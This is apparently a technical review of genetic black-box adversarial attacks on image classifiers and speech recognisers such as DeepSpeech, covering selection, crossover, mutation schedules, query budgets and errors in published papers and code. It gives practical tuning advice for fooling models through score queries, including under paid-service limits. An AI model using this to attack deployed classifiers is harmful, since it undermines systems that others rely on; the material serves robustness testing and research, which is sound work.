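GenAttack divides each fitness value by a temperature τ before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fₖ/τ)

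A high temperature evens out the chances, and a low one concentrates them on the best candidate. For three candidates with fitness −2, −3 and −5, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | −2 | −3 | −5 | Chance that both parents are the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 0.004% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 99.99% |

Alzantot and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 in their published commands for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet commands leave it at the code's default of 0.3. The paper's list of settings omits the temperature, although it can change how the search behaves.

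When both parents are the same candidate, crossover just copies it. At a temperature of 0.1, with fitness gaps like those in the table, almost every child is the best candidate plus mutation noise. The published commands use four candidates, so each generation has three children. A child of two different parents would appear about once in 3,700 generations, whereas the median attack in the paper's MNIST experiment lasted about 200 generations. The attack would be close to hill climbing, repeatedly trying several random changes to the current best image and keeping the best result. It would differ from the (1+1) evolution strategy mainly in trying several changes per round instead of one.

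How often this happens depends on the gaps between fitness values in a real population. If the values were −2.0, −2.1 and −2.3, a temperature of 0.1 would give the same 71%, 26% and 4% as a temperature of 1 in the table. Gaps that small are plausible once all the candidates descend from the same recent parent. A tester can measure this by logging the share of children with two different parents, which takes no extra queries. If the share is near zero, crossover has almost no effect and the attack is not really working as a genetic algorithm. It may still work well, but its results can't be used to judge the value of crossover.

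POBA-GA uses an older scheme called roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's chance of being selected is its share of the total fitness. This only works if all fitness values are positive, as they are in Chen and colleagues' illustration, where they range from 0.45 to 0.95. But before POBA-GA's first success, every fitness value is negative. Of two candidates at −0.9 and −0.1, the formula as printed gives the worse one a 90% chance. When only some candidates have succeeded, the shares can be negative or exceed 100%.

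POBA-GA would limit the damage by pooling parents and children after each generation and keeping the best, so good candidates survive even if they rarely become parents. An attack can therefore perform fairly well even when its selection rule favors worse candidates, so a good success rate doesn't prove that the rule is correct. Subtracting the lowest fitness from all values before computing the shares would remove the negative values, and softmax avoids the problem entirely.

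QuEry Attack selects parents by tournament. It draws 25 of its 70 candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent, then repeats the draw for the other parent. If no candidate can appear twice in one tournament, the best of the 70 wins 36% of the time, and one of the top five wins 90% of the time. This strongly favours good candidates, but it still regularly pairs different parents, unlike softmax selection at a low temperature.

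Tournament selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, so fitness values can be negative, and the target probability and the log-odds give identical results. The tournament size replaces the temperature in controlling how strongly selection favors fitter candidates, and its effect stays the same as the gaps in fitness shrink.

*MGAAttack* also uses tournaments, in a design called a microbial genetic algorithm. Two candidates compete, and the loser receives some of the winner's values and then mutates. The winner stays unchanged, so if the model always gives the same input the same score, only the loser needs a new query. The best candidate cannot lose a tournament, so the algorithm has elitism without a separate step.

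### The crossover rule in print and in code

In the GenAttack paper, Alzantot and colleagues print the following probability that a child's value comes from the first parent:

p = fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂)

The printed crossover rule would favour the better parent if fitness values were positive. But the log-odds is negative until the target's probability passes 50%, by which point the attack has already succeeded and stopped. On a model with fixed scores, crossover therefore only happens between parents with negative fitness, and the rule favours the worse one, more strongly the further behind it is. For parents at −2 and −8, the better parent supplies −2 / −10, or 20%, of the child's values. For parents at −2 and −3, it supplies 40%.

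The released code avoids this error by using the selection probabilities instead of the raw fitness values. The rule that Alzantot and colleagues use there simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F₁ − F₂)/τ))

At a temperature of 1, if the parents have fitness −2 and −8, the better one supplies 99.8% of the values. Huawei uses the same rule. The GenAttack paper's results presumably come from code like the released version, so the misprint mainly affects people who implement the attack from the paper.

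Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, also includes a version of GenAttack. Users can check the crossover rule in any version by giving the crossover function two parents with fitness −2 and −8 and counting how many of the child's values come from each. If the better parent (−2) supplies about 20%, the code follows the misprint.

Under the correct rule, the temperature acts twice, once when the attack picks the parents and again when it mixes them. If the parents' fitness differs by 1, then at a temperature of 1 the worse parent supplies on average about 826 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. At 0.3 it supplies about 106, and at 0.1 it supplies 0.14, so most children get nothing from it. Lowering the temperature thus suppresses crossover even in the rare cases when the attack picks two different parents. To get both strong selection and real mixing, an attacker could use the low temperature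 only for selection and take, say, half the values from each parent.

### What crossover contributes

Crossover can combine useful changes from different candidates, as it did in the four-pixel example. If one candidate has useful changes in the upper half of the image and another has them in the lower half, a child that takes the upper half from the first and the lower half from the second has both sets of changes.

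Whether crossover can produce such a child depends on how it combines the parents. GenAttack and POBA-GA use uniform crossover, which chooses a parent separately for each value or pixel. If both parents are equally likely to be chosen, the child gets about half of each parent's changes in every part of the image, which tends to dilute both improvements. QuEry Attack uses two-point crossover, which treats the image as one long row of pixels, picks two positions and swaps everything between them. This exchanges a horizontal band of the image and keeps the changes within it together, which suits QuEry Attack's mutations because they add whole squares of colour.

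An ablation that removes crossover and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged would show how much crossover adds. Without crossover, the attack would copy a single parent, chosen with the same selection rule, and then mutate the copy as before. None of the results below isolates crossover in this way.

Alzantot and colleagues varied the population size and mutation rate but reported no run without crossover. Their two refinements for ImageNet left crossover unchanged.

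Chen and colleagues varied the probability that a pair of parents undergoes crossover in POBA-GA. Fitness improved faster as this probability rose, so they set it to 1. They explain that mutation in POBA-GA is so rare that a child produced without crossover is often an exact copy of its parent, and the attack then uses a query to score the same image again. Almost any source of variation would have looked useful by comparison, so the result cannot be generalised to other attacks.

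POBA-GA also depends on crossover because its mutation only multiplies existing changes by a factor between 0 and 2. Mutation therefore cannot alter a pixel that has no change yet, or make a darkened pixel brighter than the original. A candidate can acquire changes in new places, or of the opposite sign, only from another candidate. GenAttack's mutation adds random noise, which can produce both kinds of change, so crossover may matter much less there.

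Lapid and colleagues tried single-point and two-point crossover and kept two-point because it performed better, though they give no figures. Both versions used crossover, so the comparison doesn't show whether crossover itself helps. Their attack could easily be used to test this without extra queries. Each pair of parents produces one child by crossover alone and two mutated children, so with 70 candidates, 23 in every new generation come from crossover alone. Recording how often one of these becomes the new best candidate would show directly whether crossover produces improvements.

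QuEry Attack's results against Square Attack provide indirect evidence. Both attacks start with coloured stripes and then add coloured squares, but Square Attack improves a single image and has no crossover. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the median numbers of queries were as follows:

| Classifier | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 276 | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 211 | 248 |
| VGG-16-BN | 77 | 86 |

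Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the 200 images for each classifier. On CIFAR-10 at the same ε, QuEry Attack succeeded slightly more often on two of three classifiers and slightly less often on the third. If crossover saved many queries, the saving should have shown up here, but differences in the attacks' fitness functions and selection could have hidden it.

At larger values of ε, the comparison provides even less evidence about crossover. With ε = 12/255 or more, QuEry Attack's median on ImageNet was at most 22 queries, fewer than the 70 candidates in its first generation, so more than half of those attacks succeeded on the starting stripes, before any crossover. Lapid and colleagues also stress how much the starting images matter.

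*MGAAttack* (2020) reports an untargeted attack that fooled VGG19 on ImageNet with only 16 queries and a success rate above 99.9%. It combined the microbial algorithm with transfer from other models and a search restricted to a discrete set of perturbations. Sixteen queries leave little time for recombination, so good starting points from transfer probably account for much of the result. A later study, *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack*, used the same kind of algorithm to fool classifiers while keeping their explanation maps similar to those for ordinary images. It succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, which shows that the algorithm is useful for other goals, but neither study isolates the effect of crossover.

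Single-point crossover normally picks one random position and joins the first parent's values before it to the second parent's values after it. In *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack*, Yang, Yuan and Cui (2021) instead try every position and keep the fittest child. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, this takes 784 evaluations per child, or 78,400 for a generation of 100 children. By comparison, GenAttack used a median of 996 queries for a complete attack on MNIST.

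They also doubled the mutation rate in the second half of the values, reasoning that these have less influence on the result. That can be true of a number written in binary, whose later digits are worth less, but in an image the second half of the values is the lower half, which can matter as much as the upper half.

Yang and colleagues tested the changes to crossover and mutation together on 15 mathematical functions and report better results than a simple genetic algorithm and two other methods on 13 of them. All the methods ran for the same number of iterations, but the new crossover evaluates many children for each one it keeps, so their algorithm used far more evaluations. A fair test would have given every method the same number of evaluations, and a second test would have measured the effects of crossover and mutation separately.

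Their attack experiment did not compare the new operators with the ordinary ones. It also had a different goal, to evolve black-and-white images from random noise until a network confidently recognised a chosen digit, with no original image to stay close to and no ε. One variant started from real images of the digit 1 and raised the network's confidence that they were 1s from 99.56% to 99.98%, so it did not cause a misclassification.

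The missing ablation would take little compute. A tester could attack the same images with the same targets and query budget, once with crossover and once with mutated copies of single parents, and compare success rates and query counts. The temperature would have to be high enough for selection to pair different parents. At 0.1, the two versions might perform equally well only because there was hardly any crossover in either.

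## Setting mutation, population and search dimension under a query limit

The population size determines how many generations a query budget allows. GenAttack counts only the N − 1 new candidates in each generation, plus one extra query for the first, so by its count G generations take

queries = G(N − 1) + 1

The released code queries all N candidates in every generation, so the median ImageNet attack, which ran for 2,216 generations and counted 11,081 queries, sent the model about 13,300 queries. A tester working under a service's query limit should count the calls the model receives rather than rely on the attack's own total.

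The query budget can change a success rate as much as any other setting. GenAttack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images with a budget of a million queries, but with 10,000 it would have succeeded on at most half of them. Huawei's version stops by default after 1,000 rounds of six candidates each, or about 6,000 queries. Even if it searched as efficiently as the original, it would fail on at least half of those images and could make an undefended model look fairly robust.

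### Population size

A larger population tries more variations in each generation but allows fewer generations within the same query budget. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 20 images with several population sizes and recorded the mean number of generations and queries until success. They chose a population of six as a reasonable balance between generations and queries. Twenty images are too few to distinguish between similar population sizes. If the standard deviation of the query counts is about as large as their mean, the standard error is about 22% of the mean.

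A simple calculation shows why small populations do well when queries are scarce. Suppose every child is a mutated copy of the best candidate, and mutation changes fitness by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. Elitism keeps the old candidate if no child beats it.

| Population size | New queries per generation | Expected gain per generation | Expected gain per query |
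|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 5 | 1.17 s | 0.23 s |
| 50 | 49 | 2.24 s | 0.046 s |
| 500 | 499 | 3.04 s | 0.006 s |

The best of 49 children gains only about twice as much as the best of five but takes almost ten times as many queries. Gain per query is highest with a population of two, which makes the attack a (1+1) evolution strategy. A population of six could still be better for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as useful crossover or dead ends that a single candidate cannot escape. It can also shorten running time, because a graphics processor can evaluate several candidates at once.

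Crossover may add little, however, if it breaks up the changes it combines. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoCo-EA* that taking values at random from two strong parents can produce children that no longer fool the classifier. Their attack is designed to avoid this, but it builds children using gradients, so an attacker with only score access cannot run it.

Even a very large population may not make up for other unsuitable settings. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) compared seven search methods, including a genetic algorithm, in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Each method tested 500 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or 250,000 queries, with all other settings at a software library's defaults. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded 25% of the time when its fitness function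 had no penalty for large changes. All of those successes came from the random starting noise in the first round.

With a penalty on perturbation size, the genetic algorithm's success rate rose to as much as 82%. This is strange because the penalty does not reward misclassification, and it suggests that the search was working badly without it. GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images at half that ε, in targeted attacks on a different network. Zarzecki and Arabas leave tuning to future work, so their results reflect the default settings more than genetic algorithms in general.

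Some evidence also favours larger populations. *EvA* (2025) describes a genetic attack that changes the connections in a graph to fool models that classify its nodes. Increasing the population helped this attack more than adding generations did. One likely reason is that each candidate is a set of connections, so crossover can combine good connections from two parents without weakening either. Restricting mutation to connections near the nodes under attack helped at every population size.

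An attacker can also keep a large population without querying all of it every round. Roith and colleagues do this with consensus-based optimisation, a method that moves candidates towards their weighted average and adds noise. They keep 50 candidates but evaluate only ten per step. A genetic attack could similarly replace a few candidates at a time and store the scores of the rest.

### Why random mutation is slow on large images

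Mutation becomes less efficient as the number of values d grows. To see by how much, suppose the fitness is approximately linear near the current candidate, so changing value i by a small amount δᵢ changes the fitness by gᵢδᵢ. Suppose also that all the slopes gᵢ have the same size g and that the attacker does not know their signs.

An attacker who knew the signs could move every value by αε in the helpful direction, for a gain of

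best gain = d · g · αε

Random mutation instead changes each value with probability ρ, by an amount drawn uniformly between −αε and αε. Each value's effect on the fitness averages zero and has variance ρ(gαε)²/3. The effects are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total is

typical gain or loss = g · αε · √(ρd/3)

Dividing this by the best gain gives

typical / best = √(ρ / 3d)

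| Values searched | d | ρ | Typical mutation as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.05 | 0.23% |
| Inception-v3 input | 268,203 | 0.005 | 0.008% |
| Inception-v3 input | 268,203 | 0.5 | 0.08% |
| 96 × 96 × 3 grid | 27,648 | 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 96 × 96 × 3 grid | 27,648 | 0.5 | 0.25% |

Half of all mutations lower the fitness, so even these small shares overstate the average child's progress. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient and get the sign of every component at once, whereas a genetic attack has to accumulate thousands of slightly favourable mutations.

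If the fitness were linear, mutating every value as strongly as possible would always be best, but with real networks the fitness is curved. Halving a mutation halves its linear effect but cuts the loss from curvature to about a quarter. Smaller mutations can therefore still improve the fitness after larger ones have stopped doing so.

### The coarser noise grid

On ImageNet, GenAttack searches over 27,648 values instead of 268,203 by storing its changes to the image on a 96 × 96 grid with three colour values per point. Before each query, it enlarges the grid to 299 × 299 by bilinear resizing, which computes each pixel's change as a weighted average of the nearest grid points. Alzantot and colleagues took the idea of a smaller search space from AutoZOOM.

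In the linear calculation, the smaller grid improves a typical mutation by a factor of √(268,203 / 27,648), or about 3.1. This assumes that neighbouring pixels mostly need to change in the same direction, so that coarse noise can still follow the gradient.

If the slopes of neighbouring pixels instead have unrelated signs, the benefit disappears. Each grid value moves about ten pixel values together, and their effects partly cancel. The combined slope is then only about 3.1 times a single pixel's slope, not ten times, and a typical mutation gains exactly as much as it would on the full image. The best change that the grid can express also falls to about a quarter of the best full-resolution change, so some attacks may become impossible. (This treats each grid value as controlling its own block of pixels and ignores the overlap in bilinear resizing.)

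GenAttack's success rates were at least as high with the refinements as without them, on both Inception-v3 and the ensemble-trained model. However, a defence that leaves a model vulnerable only to fine-grained noise could still stop an attack on the coarse grid, so an attack that fails there is worth repeating at full resolution.

A tester with the model's weights can check the assumption before starting. They compute the gradient of the fitness and sum its values within each 3 × 3 block of each colour channel. They then add up the absolute values of these block sums and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the individual gradient values. A ratio near 1 means that neighbouring gradient values mostly have the same sign. If the values are equal in size, unrelated signs give a ratio of about 0.27, and alternating signs give less.

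Alzantot and colleagues report GenAttack results only for a 96 × 96 grid, so that size may not be the best choice. Roith and colleagues, for instance, illustrate low-resolution attacks on ImageNet with a 50 × 50 grid.

### Reducing mutation when progress stops

GenAttack's other refinement on ImageNet is annealing, which here means starting with strong mutation and reducing it when the search gets stuck. The paper gives the rule as

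ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 · 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 · 0.9ᵏ)

The counter k starts at zero and rises by one whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 consecutive generations. Each increase cuts both settings by 10% until each reaches its minimum.

| k | ρ | α | Generations without progress | Queries counted by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 500 | 2,500 |
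| 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

The mutation range reaches its minimum at k = 10 and the mutation probability at k = 16. By then the model has received 9,600 unproductive queries, including repeated evaluations of the best candidate. In the linear calculation, the typical mutation size is proportional to α√ρ, so it falls about sixfold over the schedule.

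Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than the fixed mutation rates they tried. They explain that strong mutation explores well at first, while weaker mutation refines a candidate that is already close to success. They do not say how many images this comparison used.

The rule in Alzantot's code waits 300 generations, instead of the printed rule's 100, while the target class trails the leading class by at least 0.40 in probability. An attack that stayed in this phase for the median 2,216 generations could reduce its settings at most seven times, to ρ = 0.24 and α = 0.19. Many successful attacks therefore probably ended before mutation reached its minimum.

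The code also measures progress by the gap in raw probability between the target and the leading class, although it selects parents by log-odds. Suppose the target's probability doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 while the leading class rises from 0.900 to 0.901. The target's log-odds have improved, but the gap has widened, so the code counts a generation without progress. Any narrowing of the gap, however small, restarts the count, so the rule can miss an attack that is progressing too slowly to finish within its budget.

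With a budget of 10,000 queries, or about 2,000 generations, the code's 300-generation wait allows at most six reductions. To fit the full schedule into half of that budget, a tester would have to shorten the wait to about 60 generations. The counter never decreases, so mutation stays weak even if the search later reaches a region where larger steps would help. Genetic attacks on speech use the opposite rule, momentum mutation, which raises ρ when progress slows.

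Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, tested mutation probabilities more systematically. They tried every combination of three population sizes, three numbers of generations, three crossover probabilities and three mutation probabilities, with 30 runs of each. The best settings were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Values tried |
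|---|---|---|---|
| Population size | 50 | 100 | 50, 100, 200 |
| Generations | 400 | 400 | 200, 300, 400 |
| Crossover probability | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 |
| Mutation probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |

The highest mutation probability tried worked best on both datasets, so an even higher one might have worked better. The largest population did not perform best on either dataset, even though the experiment limited generations rather than queries, which normally favours large populations.

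These values do not carry over directly to GenAttack, because Nesmachnow and Toutouh searched a very different space. Their attack evolves the 80 or 100 numbers from which an image generator produces a new image, with no limit ε, rather than adding noise to an existing image. If each of 100 numbers mutates independently with probability 0.001, about 90% of children have no mutations, which may be why the lowest rate did poorly. On GenAttack's coarse grid, the same rate would change about 28 values per child. A tester moving to a new search space should therefore consider both ρ and ρd, the expected number of values that mutate.

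### What the ninefold gain shows

Together, the coarse grid and annealing reduced GenAttack's median query count 8.8-fold on Inception-v3 and 7.5-fold on the ensemble-trained model. These comparisons do not show how much each refinement contributes, because they introduce both at once.

The published commands reveal a further difference, in the strength of mutation. They also depart from the paper's settings on small images:

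| Run | N | ρ | α | Approximate query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, paper | 6 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| MNIST, published command | 4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10, published command | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet without refinements, published command | 6 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 2,500,000 |
| ImageNet with refinements, published command | 6 | 0.50, falling to 0.10 | 0.40, falling to 0.15 | 500,000 |

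The paper's ImageNet budget of one million queries falls between the budgets in the two ImageNet commands. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 commands set the selection temperature to 0.1. The ImageNet commands do not set it, but they also run at 0.1 because the launch script's default overrides the 0.3 in the attack code.

In the run without refinements, ρ is one-twentieth of the refined run's minimum and one-hundredth of its starting value. If the paper's baseline used the same settings, the experiment compared annealed strong mutation with very weak fixed mutation. According to the linear calculation, typical mutations in the refined run are 27 times larger at the start and 4.5 times larger at the minimum, before the coarse grid adds a factor of up to 3.1. The actual 8.8-fold saving is smaller than most combinations of these factors, as expected on a curved loss. Stronger mutation alone could explain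 much of the saving, and a fixed ρ of 0.1 might have done nearly as well as annealing.

Three more runs on the same images and targets would separate these effects. The first would use the coarse grid with the baseline's weak mutation, and the second would use the full grid with annealing. The third would use the coarse grid with ρ fixed at 0.1 and α at 0.15, to show whether reducing mutation over time helps.

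For small images, the mutation strength α√ρ is 0.22 in the paper, 0.27 in the MNIST command and 0.06 in the CIFAR-10 command. The CIFAR-10 command also fails as published because it calls the model "cifar10" and the launch script accepts only "cifar". Correcting only the name leaves the attack with much weaker mutation than the paper describes and less than a third of the query budget.

In Alzantot's code, annealing is on by default, and the options for ρ and α then set minimum values instead of fixed ones. A user who enters a mutation rate above 0.5 or a range above 0.4 turns off annealing for that setting without any warning.

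### Recognising and correcting poor settings

If the best fitness stops improving early, the tester should check how many children beat the best candidate. In the linear calculation, about half of the best candidate's mutated copies score higher than it does. A share near zero suggests that mutation is too strong for the curvature, so the tester should lower α or ρ, or shorten the wait before annealing. If many children improve but each gains very little, mutation is probably too weak, and the tester can raise α and ρ. If the scores do not change, the service may be rounding them, and a different mutation rate may not help.

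A population of nearly identical candidates is another warning sign. The tester can measure how much they differ by averaging the difference between pairs of candidates and dividing by ε. Selection may keep choosing the same parent, which a higher temperature corrects, or too few values may be mutating. Adding candidates rarely fixes either problem, since the new ones will also be near-copies, and each takes a query.

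A good setting can still produce many values at the limit ε. If the fitness is linear, the best possible change puts every value at +ε or −ε. But part of a mutation can have no effect if an attack clips changes only before a query, as the released code does, and lets the stored values move past the limit. For example, if ε is 0.05 and mutation lowers a stored value from 0.09 to 0.07, the classifier receives 0.05 both before and after the mutation.

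Stored values can drift this far quickly. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the random changes to a value reach a standard deviation of ε after about 38 successive mutations. Values well outside the limit may then need several mutations in the right direction before the image changes.

Roith and colleagues measured the effect of this problem with a different evolution strategy, in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05. When they clipped changes only before each query, the median was 729 queries and 0.5% of attacks failed. When they used a formula that keeps every change within the limit, the median was 645 queries and no attacks failed. In GenAttack, the simplest correction is to clip the stored changes after mutation. This also works on the coarse grid, because bilinear resizing only averages grid values, so no pixel can change by more than the largest of them.

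Tuning itself uses many queries. Running each of the 81 combinations that Nesmachnow and Toutouh tried on 20 images, with 10,000 queries per image, would take 16.2 million queries. At the price of $2.40 per thousand that Ilyas and colleagues cite, this would cost about $39,000. An evaluator with a local copy of the model can afford such a search much more easily than an outsider attacking a paid service. Counting only the queries in the final attack therefore understates what an outsider would need, unless the settings were tuned on another model.

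Tuning should use different images from the final test but the same attack goal and query budget. In Roith and colleagues' untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, consensus-based optimisation needed a median of 120 queries, compared with 1,072 for natural evolution strategies. In targeted attacks with the same settings, it needed 7,800, compared with 7,651 for natural evolution strategies, and failed about twice as often. Mutation rates and population sizes chosen for untargeted attacks may likewise work poorly for targeted ones.

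## Adapting the attack to speech recognition

At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second recording has about five times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and a five-second recording has about three times as many as the coarse grid that GenAttack searches on ImageNet. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, tried the interpolation methods that image attacks commonly use to search a coarse grid and found that they reproduced audio badly. Restricting the noise to low frequencies did not help much either, because many frequency components had to change before the transcript did. Genetic attacks on speech have therefore mostly searched over every sample.

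Adapting the attack to speech depends even more on the model's output than on the size of its input. A keyword classifier picks one word from a short list, so the attacker can use the image method almost unchanged. A recogniser that transcribes sentences can return any text, so the attacker needs a new way to measure how close a candidate is to the target.

### Single spoken words

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", with about 90% accuracy. They chose a genetic algorithm partly because they believed the network's audio features blocked gradients. The algorithm bases fitness on the target word's score and applies softmax selection, crossover and mutation as in GenAttack. But the printed version has no elitism. It mutates every child and discards all the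 parents, so it can lose its best candidate.

The attack limits the noise by changing only the 8 lowest bits of each 16-bit sample. This can shift a sample by at most 255, or 0.8% of the largest possible amplitude (32,768). Such noise is faint in a loud recording, but it can reach a tenth of the speech's amplitude in a quiet recording that peaks at 2,550. The limit also holds only if the code overwrites the low bits. The printed algorithm has no clipping step, so an implementation that instead keeps adding noise could shift a sample by more than 255.

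Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words, giving 4,500 source-target pairs. The attack succeeded on 87% of the pairs within 500 iterations, in a median time of 37 seconds, and an untargeted version always succeeded. The paper omits the population size, so readers cannot convert the 500 iterations into a query count.

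In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word for 89%, the attacker's target for 0.6% and another word for 9.4%. The test had no unaltered clips for comparison, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) included unaltered clips when they tested a different attack on the same kind of keyword network. Their 200 listeners recognised 93.5% of the originals and 92% of the altered clips, though 38.5% of listeners called the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% called them noisy.

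### From audio frames to text

Baidu designed the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, and Mozilla released an open-source version of it. The network divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a blank symbol that stands for no character.

The simplest way to turn these probabilities into text is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges adjacent repeats, and then deletes the blanks. If an underscore stands for the blank, "oo_nn" becomes "on". A double letter needs a blank between its two letters, so "to_o" becomes "too" but "tooo" becomes "to".

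Many frame sequences, called alignments, produce the same text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities. Suppose a very short recording has three frames, and the network considers only two letters and the blank:

| Frame | o | n | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "on". The probability of each is the product of its three entries in the table:

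| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| o o n | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| o n n | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| o _ n | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| _ o n | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| o n _ | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |

They add up to 0.519. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this total:

CTC loss = −log P(target text) = −log 0.519 = 0.66

*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) uses the negative of the CTC loss as fitness. With this loss, the attacker does not have to decide in advance where in the recording each letter should go. The fitness is the logarithm of the target text's probability, so it helps selection early in an attack, as GenAttack's log-odds do.

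The candidate with the lowest loss does not always decode to the target. For example, the target might be "a" in a recording with two frames. In one candidate, both frames give "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The total probability of "a" is 0.64, but greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty transcript. In another candidate, both frames give "a" 0.5, "b" 0.4 and the blank 0.1. This candidate decodes to "a", although the total probability of "a" is only 0.35 and the loss is therefore higher.

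Taori and colleagues' published algorithm decodes only the candidate with the lowest loss, so it would miss this success. An implementation can decode every candidate without extra queries because it already has the frame probabilities.

### The two stages of the hybrid attack

Taori and colleagues combine genetic search with gradient estimation. The attack starts with identical copies of the original recording. In each generation, it computes every candidate's CTC loss, keeps the best candidates as possible parents, and selects pairs of them by softmax. Crossover takes about half of a child's samples from each parent, and mutation then adds random noise.

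To make the noise harder to hear, the attack passes it through a high-pass filter that removes frequencies below 7 kHz. Audio sampled at 16 kHz can contain frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so the filter leaves noise between 7 and 8 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

The printed algorithm filters one random number at a time, which has no effect on frequency, so an implementation has to filter a whole noise signal. If it then adds the noise only at randomly chosen samples, the gaps spread most of the noise back across all frequencies. When mutation picks each sample with probability ρ, on average only a fraction ρ of the noise power keeps its original frequencies. At ρ = 0.01, about 87% of the power ends up below 7 kHz. Filtering the candidate's total change after crossover and mutation avoids this problem.

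The second stage starts when the best candidate's text is within two edits of the target. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, so "turn lift" is one edit from "turn left". Taori and colleagues reason that random mutation is useful while many changes could help, but that getting the last few characters right requires small changes in particular places.

The second stage estimates slopes as ZOO does, but it nudges each sample in only one direction and compares the result with the current candidate, so each slope takes one extra query instead of two. Measuring every slope in a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries, so the attack adjusts only 100 randomly chosen samples in each step. These adjustments are not high-pass filtered, and changing a single sample adds a tiny click that contains all frequencies equally. Random-direction estimates, like those of Ilyas and colleagues,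 would capture about as much of the gradient per query without concentrating the change in a few samples.

The printed algorithm checks the edit distance in every generation. If a step in the second stage makes the text worse, the attack can return to genetic search.

### Momentum mutation and its missing cap

The hybrid attack adjusts the mutation probability after each generation of genetic search:

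ρ_new = a · ρ_old + b / |current best score − previous best score|

Taori and colleagues write the coefficients a and b as α and β, but their α is unrelated to the mutation range. The first term carries over part of the old probability, which is why they call the method momentum mutation. The second term grows as progress slows. They argue that a beneficial combination of mutations may take several steps to appear, and that rare mutations disappear from the population before they can accumulate.

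If the best score changes by the same amount g in every generation, the probability approaches

ρ = b / [g(1 − a)]

The following values use a = 0.9 and b = 0.001, chosen for illustration:

| Change in best score per generation | Value that ρ approaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 |

The last value is above 1, so it is not a valid probability, and every sample mutates in every child. The rule also divides by zero if the score does not change. Adding elitism would make this common, because on a deterministic model the best score stays the same whenever no child improves on it.

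A single near-tie can also disrupt many later generations. With the same coefficients, a change of 0.0001 adds 10 to ρ. Even if progress then resumes, the first term takes 22 generations to bring the value back below 1. A usable version needs a smallest allowed change g_min and a cap ρ_max:

ρ_new = min(ρ_max, a · ρ_old + b / max(|change|, g_min))

The cap also helps control loudness. The printed algorithm never clips a candidate to a perturbation limit, so more noise generally accumulates with more mutation.

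Because of the absolute value, a sudden loss of fitness reduces the second term just as a sudden gain does, so the attack mutates less after either. A tester could instead use only improvements in the best score and count any decline as no progress.

Taori and colleagues say that momentum mutation converged faster than a constant mutation probability, but they give no figures. They also say it encourages exploration at the start and reduces it at the end. The formula does this only if the score changes more quickly near the end. If the search improves quickly at first and then slows, mutation would increase.

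### What the hybrid achieved on DeepSpeech

Taori and colleagues attacked the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, a public collection of read speech. Each target was two words drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. After 3,000 generations, 35 recordings decoded exactly to their targets, 22 of them within the first 1,000 generations. With a sample of 100, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 45%.

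The mean final edit distance was 2.3. The 35 successes each count as zero in that mean, so the failures averaged about 3.5 edits from their targets. At least some of them must have ended outside the two-edit range in which the attack estimates gradients.

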